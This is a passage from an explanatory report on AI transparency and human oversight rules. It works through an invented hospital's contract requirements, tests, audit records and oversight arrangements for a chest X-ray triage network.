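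### Aviation: different explanations for the cockpit and the laboratory

The AI Act largely leaves aviation to aviation law, so Articles 13 and 14 do not directly bind the maker of a cockpit system. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, and the European Union's regulation extended that duty to more parts of the law.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not the most autonomous ones. The guidance defines explainability partly by the reader's needs. The information has to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right moment.

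EASA distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Operational explainability serves pilots and air traffic controllers while they work. A pilot with ten seconds to respond to a warning may need to know only which runway it concerns and whether the system is operating within its tested conditions. The other kind serves the engineers who develop and approve the system, and the investigators who examine it after an accident. They can spend weeks on their analysis, and they need recorded data.

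Explanations do not replace testing under EASA's guidance. Developers are also asked for "learning assurance", which is evidence that they controlled the data and training and that the model performs as intended on cases it has not seen. The guidance addresses human factors separately. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. Of the rules compared here, EASA's come closest to combining all three views, perhaps because aviation already had a long practice of investigating accidents in detail.

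### What "sufficiently transparent" leaves open

Regulators use different terms but agree on several points. They want to know what a system is for and how well it works, and how much explanation they expect depends on who will read it and on the risk. They also accept deep networks in principle. None of the rules compared here sets a minimum for how many errors people must catch with the help of an explanation.

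The AI Act's phrase "sufficiently transparent" leaves open several points that decide real cases. The Act ties transparency to what deployers can interpret, but a deployer is an organisation, and a hospital's imaging specialist may understand an output that a junior doctor does not. The Act also doesn't specify how faithfully an explanation must reflect the way the system reached its output. One provider could offer a heat map that had passed tests with planted faults, another a heat map that had passed no tests, and a third no heat map but very low error rates. Each could argue that its system was transparent enough for appropriate use.

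Who decides whether an AI system is transparent enough depends on the sector. X-ray software goes through the same approval procedure as other medical devices, often with a notified body, so an outside assessor may ask to see the evidence. Among the systems listed in Annex III, the EU AI Act currently provides for notified bodies only for biometric systems. A company that sells credit-scoring software therefore decides for itself whether its product is transparent enough, and an authority might not examine that judgement until after a bank has started using the software to refuse people.

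## A worked set of requirements for a hospital imaging system

A hospital can define "sufficiently transparent" in its contract with the provider where the law leaves the term undefined. The hospital in this example is invented, as are its figures, patient and pass conditions. It takes 200 chest X-rays a day, and radiologists read all of them. A deep network scores each new X-ray for pneumonia, and the software moves those that score 0.40 or more to the front of the reading list.

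Ten per cent of the X-rays show pneumonia. That figure is plausible, since *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1 to 20 per cent for abnormal findings in general. The network flags 90 per cent of the X-rays that show pneumonia and 10 per cent of those that don't.

| Per day | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to the front | 18 | 18 | 36 |
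| Left in the ordinary list | 2 | 162 | 164 |

The two patients in the bottom row are in the most danger, because their X-rays wait behind everyone else's. A heat map that explains flags doesn't help them, because the network didn't flag their X-rays. Sorting also makes pneumonia rarer in the ordinary list, at 1.2 per cent instead of 10. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* describes a "prevalence effect", in which baggage screeners and radiologists are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. So the radiologists may also be more likely to overlook the cases that the network missed.

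*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should express safety requirements partly as explainability requirements. This hospital's safety requirement is that no patient with pneumonia should wait more than four hours for a reading because of the system's sorting. An explanation is worth requiring if it helps someone prevent such a delay or find its cause.

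### From a slogan to something testable

The first draft of the contract contains the sentence "The system shall be explainable." *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) offers a guideline for improving such sentences. Under this guideline, an explainability requirement should state who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form, in how much detail, and how to check that the system meets the requirement. Writers should also avoid terms like "appropriate" or "intuitive", put separate goals into separate requirements, and state who acts, what triggers the explanation and what the result should be.

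One of their examples shows how a requirement can look specific and still fail. It required a mathematics app to provide explanations that made its interface easier to understand, such as tooltips and clear error messages. It did not specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to tell whether they had worked.

The hospital can rewrite its own sentence in five steps:

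1. Name the person. "The system shall be explainable to the radiologist who reads the X-ray."
2. Give her question. "The system shall show the radiologist which parts of the X-ray led to the flag."
3. Fix the moment. "When a radiologist opens a flagged X-ray, the system shall show her which parts of it led to the flag."
4. Fix the form. "When a radiologist opens a flagged X-ray, the viewer shall outline the parts that raised the pneumonia score most, covering no more than 10 per cent of the image."
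5. Add a check. "On 200 X-rays with a planted mark that the network relies on, the outline shall include the mark at least 180 times."

A requirement should cover only one thing, so the fifth sentence becomes a separate requirement. A time limit for drawing the outline would also be separate.

The result is well written, but it may still be the wrong thing to ask for. The developers Obaidi and colleagues surveyed often ranked correctness among the most important properties of a requirement, but the researchers left it out of the guideline because nobody can judge it from the text alone. In this case, heat maps have done little to help radiologists catch errors, so the hospital should show the outlines to its engineers first and add them to the radiologists' screens only if a test shows they help radiologists.

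The guideline also allows developers to change the system so that nobody needs the explanation. For example, if a radiologist keeps asking whether a scanner mark affected the network's output, it would be better for the software to cover such marks before the network processes the image.

The evidence behind the guideline is thin. Twenty people, mostly young software developers, ranked the properties. Six practitioners then wrote requirements 23.5 per cent faster with a tool based on the guideline, but they had all written by hand first, so practice may explain some of the gain. But most of the properties are long-established rules for writing software requirements, and they are easy to apply.

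### What the provider has to deliver

The provider wants to sell a deep network, so it has to show what the hospital gains from one. Alattal and colleagues, who report on an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator, prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well. Their own demonstration is a good reason to check whether it does. They trained three models to predict heart attacks from 22 facts about each of 10,000 synthetic patients, and measured how often each model ranked a patient who had had a heart attack above one who had not. The neural network did worst, at 80 per cent. Logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, reached 90 per cent, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 96.

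Images may give a different result, so the provider compares its network with a concept bottleneck model on 10,000 of the hospital's old X-rays, 1,000 of which show pneumonia. With both models set to flag 10 per cent of the X-rays without pneumonia, the network flags 900 of the pneumonia cases and the bottleneck model flags 850. At 20 pneumonia cases a day, the network moves about one more patient a day to the front of the list. The hospital decided in advance that a gain of three percentage points would justify a less readable model. The network's gain is five points, so the hospital accepts it.

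The outlines have to be faithful. *In Terms of Explainability* requires explanations that follow from "provably correct" models of the system, but nobody has such a model of a deep network, so the hospital sets a measured threshold instead. The provider trains a copy of the network to rely on a small planted mark, and the outlines for that copy have to include the mark on at least 180 of 200 X-rays. Without the size limit, an outline around the whole image would always pass.

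A method that only traces sharp edges could pass too, since the mark has sharp edges. So the provider also confirms that the ordinary network's scores stay the same when someone erases the mark, then runs the same 200 X-rays through that network. The outline must include the mark on no more than 30 of them. An outline placed at random would include it on about 20.

Planted marks test the method on an artificial fault. For ordinary X-rays, the provider can use a deletion test, but it has to fill the gap left by the outlined part. Suppose an X-ray scores 0.70. It scores 0.45 with a grey patch in the gap and 0.30 with the same part of a healthy lung, so the outlined part accounts for 0.25 or 0.40 of the score, depending on the filling. Choosing the filling is like choosing a reference customer, and the contract specifies the healthy-lung filling and the X-rays it comes from. With that filling,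 removing the outlined part must lower the score at least twice as much as removing a random part of the same size.

A score of 0.50 means little to a radiologist by itself, so the viewer also displays the percentage of earlier X-rays with similar scores that showed pneumonia. In each range of scores, this figure must be within five percentage points of the true percentage. Checking this takes about 400 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses per range, because in a smaller sample chance alone could shift the measured percentage by more than five points.

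A network can also give a confident score to an image unlike any it has learned from, such as a child's chest or an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine. *AT-CXR* (2025) describes a system that decides case by case whether to label a chest X-ray automatically, analyse it further or pass it to a human reader. The hospital needs a simpler, separate check that flags images outside the system's tested limits. A radiologist reads those within an hour, whatever their score. The check must flag at least 95 per cent of such images and no more than 2 per cent of ordinary X-rays, or about four a day.

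### The parts that reproducible explanations need

A hospital can show what a radiologist saw on her screen a year ago only if it has kept the explanation together with everything that produced it. The X-SYS architecture (Labarta et al.) divides the software for this into five components.

| Component | Its job in the hospital | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| User interface services | Give radiologists a simple view and engineers a detailed one | Everyone gets the same screen, whatever they need to do |
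| Explanation services | Draw the outlines | The network produces scores and nothing else |
| Model services | Run the network, identify its version and keep old versions available | Nobody can rerun an X-ray on the network that scored it |
| Data services | Store X-rays, healthy-lung fillings and past outlines, with their versions | Nobody can tell which filling an outline used |
| Orchestration and governance | Pass requests between the other parts, control access and keep the audit log | Nobody can find out who changed a setting |

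Explanations also have to arrive quickly. Labarta and colleagues cite research finding that a delay of more than about one second interrupts a user's thinking, and some explanation methods take far more computing than others. SemanticLens, the system they use to illustrate X-SYS, runs the slow calculations in advance. The hospital can likewise draw each outline when the X-ray arrives and store the exact version that anyone later sees. If the method samples at random, as LIME does, the hospital must also store the number that started the random sequence, or a second run will give a slightly different outline.

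The engineers' view can let them experiment with the model. In one demonstration, a model failed to recognise a melanoma in a picture to which someone had added the word "regular". SemanticLens identified a component that responded to written marks. The user can multiply such a component's output by (1 + m), for any m from −1 to 1. When m was set to −1, which reduces the output to zero, the model recognised the melanoma again. A hospital engineer who suspected that the network was reacting to a scanner mark could try the same thing.

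Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they have demonstrated X-SYS with only one system and that nobody has validated its benefit for designers. For the hospital, X-SYS is mainly useful as a list of parts to ask the provider about. To check that the parts work, hospital staff rerun 20 random past X-rays each month and should get the same outlines and the same scores to three decimal places.

### One disputed X-ray

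Omar had a chest X-ray at 14:10 on 3 March. A radiologist read it at 22:40 and found pneumonia, and Omar wants to know why the X-ray went unread for eight and a half hours.

An auditor starts with the decision log. It must let her reconstruct what happened to each X-ray, so it records the times, the model version, the score, any outline and warnings, the settings in force and what the radiologist did. Omar's X-ray scored 0.31 on version 4.2 of the network, too low to move it forward. It came from a new portable machine that had set off the out-of-scope warning on every image. The imaging manager had grown tired of this and switched off warnings for that machine on 20 February.

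The auditor might run the X-ray again to check the score. By then the hospital has installed version 4.3, which gives the X-ray a score of 0.46. If she used that version, she would wrongly conclude that the network had moved Omar's X-ray to the front and that the radiologists had ignored it. The stored copy of version 4.2 gives 0.31 again.

Next she reads the model card, a short document that states what a model is for and how well it did in tests. It must let her work out whether the hospital used the network within its tested limits. In the tests on this card, the network found 90 per cent of pneumonia cases on X-rays from three makes of machine. The new portable machine is a fourth make, so that figure does not cover it.

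The data record covers where the training and test X-rays came from, who labelled them, and which patients and machines are missing from them. An outline cannot replace it. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used its inputs from those that also cover how training produced the model. They point out that people investigating a mistake want to know where else the model will make it. According to the data record, none of the training X-rays came from the fourth make of machine, so Omar was probably not the only patient affected. The hospital has to check everyone X-rayed on that machine since 20 February.

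The last document is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It must let the auditor trace each safety claim to its evidence. In this safety case, the provider and the hospital argue that the system is safe to use with unfamiliar machines because the warning brings their X-rays to a radiologist within an hour. That argument failed when the manager switched off the warning, but nobody revised the document.

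The hospital can now tell Omar that he waited because a manager had turned off a safeguard on a machine whose images the network had not been trained on. A heat map could not have shown this. To check whether its records are good enough in general, the hospital asks an outside auditor once a year to reconstruct how ten randomly chosen X-rays were handled, using only the documents.

### People with the power to step in

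Omar's case raises the question of why a manager could switch off a warning at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. People in the first layer watch single outputs in real time, those in the second look for patterns across many cases, and those in the third enforce laws and contracts. In the paper's example of AI for head scans, the radiologist can override any output, and senior staff can restrict or suspend the system. The paper also applies its template to a hiring system and identifies a risk that the two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

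The hospital names a senior radiologist as imaging safety lead and gives her one day a week for the work. Nobody else may switch off a warning, and she can stop the sorting at once without asking a manager. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends against choosing overseers who benefit when someone approves the system's outputs. This would rule out the imaging manager if he had to meet a target for clearing the list quickly. Twice a year the lead stops the sorting without notice, and the list must return to order of arrival within ten minutes.

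Radiologists need to be able to act on their disagreements with the network. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's article on human oversight into questions for people who build or use hiring systems. Its questions about whether staff can override outputs outside a fixed set of exceptions, and whether their disagreements with the system feed into its updates, also suit a hospital well. In this hospital, a radiologist can move any X-ray up or down the list without permission, and the provider has 30 days to respond when radiologists repeatedly disagree with the network about similar images.

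Radiologists also need time. The hospital schedules three minutes per X-ray, which comes to ten hours of their work a day, and it must not shorten this on the grounds that the software seems to be doing well. It does not ask radiologists to commit to a diagnosis before they see the network's output, because in this system an X-ray's place at the front of the list would already reveal that output.

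### Testing oversight with planted errors

Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon in a bag, so many airports project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this practice. Regulators in many countries require it, and it also helps identify staff who miss too much. One weakness is that some of the images look unrealistic.

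The hospital can avoid this weakness by using real X-rays that the network got wrong, from past patients whose diagnoses are now certain. Each quarter, ten radiologists each read 60 old X-rays mixed into their ordinary work. The network was right about 48 of them and wrong about 12, including some cases of pneumonia that it missed. The viewer shows the network's output for half of the 48 and half of the 12, and hides it for the rest. Radiologists know that some X-rays are tests but not which ones. After a radiologist signs her report on a test X-ray, the viewer shows a notice that it was a test, and the report is not sent on.

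Over a year this gives 240 readings in which a radiologist saw a wrong output and 240 readings of similar X-rays in which she did not. If radiologists on their own read 70 per cent of those X-rays correctly, the hospital can measure the drop in accuracy caused by wrong outputs to within about eight percentage points. It sets the limit at a drop of ten points. The measurement is precise enough to detect a failure close in size to the one in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

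The hospital will probably do better on the test than in practice. A fifth of the test's outputs are wrong, twice the network's usual rate, and radiologists who keep seeing errors may become more careful. Including the same number of errors at the usual rate would require each radiologist to read 120 X-rays instead of 60, which would take twice as long.

A hospital that cannot run a continuous programme could copy a smaller design. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI made at least one false finding in half of the cases.

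The hospital should not use the results to rank individual radiologists. Each radiologist sees only 24 wrong outputs a year, so a score could easily be 18 points too high or too low by chance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, but warns that employers may use such data to judge staff. If the department as a whole fails, the hospital should change part of the arrangement, such as the reading time or the display.

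All this takes more effort than a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with experiments in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist could confirm that someone had told the radiologists about automation bias, but not whether they ever reject a wrong flag. An experiment can test that, but it takes time and expertise, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that, in hindsight, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. The hospital should therefore write down its pass conditions before it sees any results.

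### Between tests, and after a complaint

The safety lead reviews the system's figures every week. Radiologists normally reject about half of the flags, because about half are wrong. If they reject only 35 per cent for several weeks, the network may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking. To find out which, the lead has a colleague reread 50 of the accepted flags. She also compares the number of X-rays taken with the number scored, because Gaube and colleagues list images that never reach the AI server among the possible failures.

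Omar complained because he knew he had waited. Other patients may never learn that software sorted their X-rays, and EU law normally gives them no right to an explanation of the sorting. This hospital tells patients about it in their appointment letters. Any patient can ask when a radiologist read their X-ray, what the network's output was and whether it affected their wait. A radiologist who was not involved then rereads the image within two days, and the patient gets a written answer within 14. If the safety lead finds a harmful delay, the hospital contacts the patient without waiting for a complaint.

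### The full set

Herrmann observes that everyday practice only partly reflects the rules managers issue. The evidence in this table therefore comes from tests and records of what people did, and a written policy does not count as evidence.

| Requirement | Owner | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified model | Provider | Comparison with an interpretable model on 10,000 local X-rays | Network finds at least 3 points more pneumonia with equal false flags |
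| Faithful outlines | Provider | 200 X-rays with a planted mark | Outline includes the mark at least 180 times if the network relies on it, at most 30 if not |
| Fixed reference | Provider | Removal test with the agreed filling | Score falls at least twice as far as for a random part |
| Meaningful scores | Provider | 400 confirmed X-rays per score range | Displayed and true shares of pneumonia within 5 points |
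| Out-of-scope warning | Provider | 100 unsuitable and 1,000 ordinary X-rays | Catches at least 95 and wrongly stops at most 20 |
| Repeatable explanations | Hospital IT | Monthly rerun of 20 past X-rays | Same scores and outlines for all 20 |
| Audit trail | Safety lead | Yearly exercise with an outside auditor | Auditor reconstructs all ten X-rays |
| Power to stop | Hospital director | Two unannounced drills a year | Normal order returns within 10 minutes |
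| Power to override | Head of radiology | Log of moved X-rays and the provider's replies | No move needs permission; replies within 30 days |
| Reading time | Head of radiology | Staff rota and daily X-ray counts | At least 3 minutes per X-ray on 95% of days |
| Planted errors | Safety lead | 480 test readings a year | Wrong outputs lower accuracy by no more than 10 points |
| Monitoring | Safety lead | Weekly figures and rereadings | Lead records a cause and a response for every unusual week |
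| Patient route | Complaints office | Complaint files and the lead's list of delays | Rereading in 2 days, answer in 14, and contact after every harmful delay |

Each item has to pass on its own. The hospital switches the system on only after the provider's items pass, and it stops the sorting if one of the hospital's own items fails and nobody can fix it quickly.

### What each view would drop

Supporters of each view would find some of these items unnecessary. The costs are rough estimates for the invented hospital. The last column lists what the hospital had to decide by judgement because no study settles it.

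| Requirement | Who would drop it | Main cost | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified model | Performance-first, socio-technical | Building a second model | The 3-point margin |
| Faithful outlines | Performance-first | Training an extra network | Both limits |
| Fixed reference | Performance-first | Very little | The filling and the factor of two |
| Meaningful scores | Nobody | Confirming several hundred diagnoses | The 5-point limit |
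| Out-of-scope warning | Nobody | About four needless urgent readings a day | Both limits and the one-hour rule |
| Repeatable explanations | Performance-first | Keeping old versions in working order | The sample of 20 |
| Audit trail | Model-centred | A few days of an auditor's time a year | The whole item |
| Power to stop | Model-centred | A senior radiologist's day each week | The whole item |
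| Power to override | Model-centred, performance-first | Very little | The whole item |
| Reading time | Model-centred, performance-first | Ten radiologist-hours a day | The 3 minutes |
| Planted errors | Model-centred | 30 radiologist-hours a quarter | The 10-point limit |
| Monitoring | Model-centred | Part of the lead's day, plus rereadings | What counts as unusual |
| Patient route | Model-centred | A second reading for each complaint | The whole item |

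Some of these entries are debatable. Rudin would probably drop the outlines too, since they are a separate explanation. Someone who puts performance first might keep the power to override if radiologists' changes improved the order of the list. On the socio-technical view, the hospital could skip the comparison with an interpretable model, since SecureCorp got its analysts to use Atlas without changing the model. That view gives no reason to drop anything else, so it leads to the longest and most expensive set of requirements.

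The items that rest wholly on judgement may still be sound. Rotterdam shows what can happen when nobody is clearly responsible for a system, and Omar's case would be impossible to sort out without an audit trail. But nobody has compared similar hospitals with and without these measures. For other items, experiments support having a requirement but not the exact threshold. For example, they show that some heat maps barely depend on the network, but not whether the hospital should require 180 correct outlines or 190.

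Reading time is the most expensive item, and the hospital will be tempted to cut it first, because faster reading may be the reason it bought the software. Herrmann says organisations can either use only AI that has proved highly reliable or use less reliable AI under strict human oversight. If the hospital cannot afford the reading time or the 30 hours of tests a quarter, it has ruled out the second option. It should then keep reading X-rays in the order they arrive until a network has proved highly reliable in hospitals like its own.
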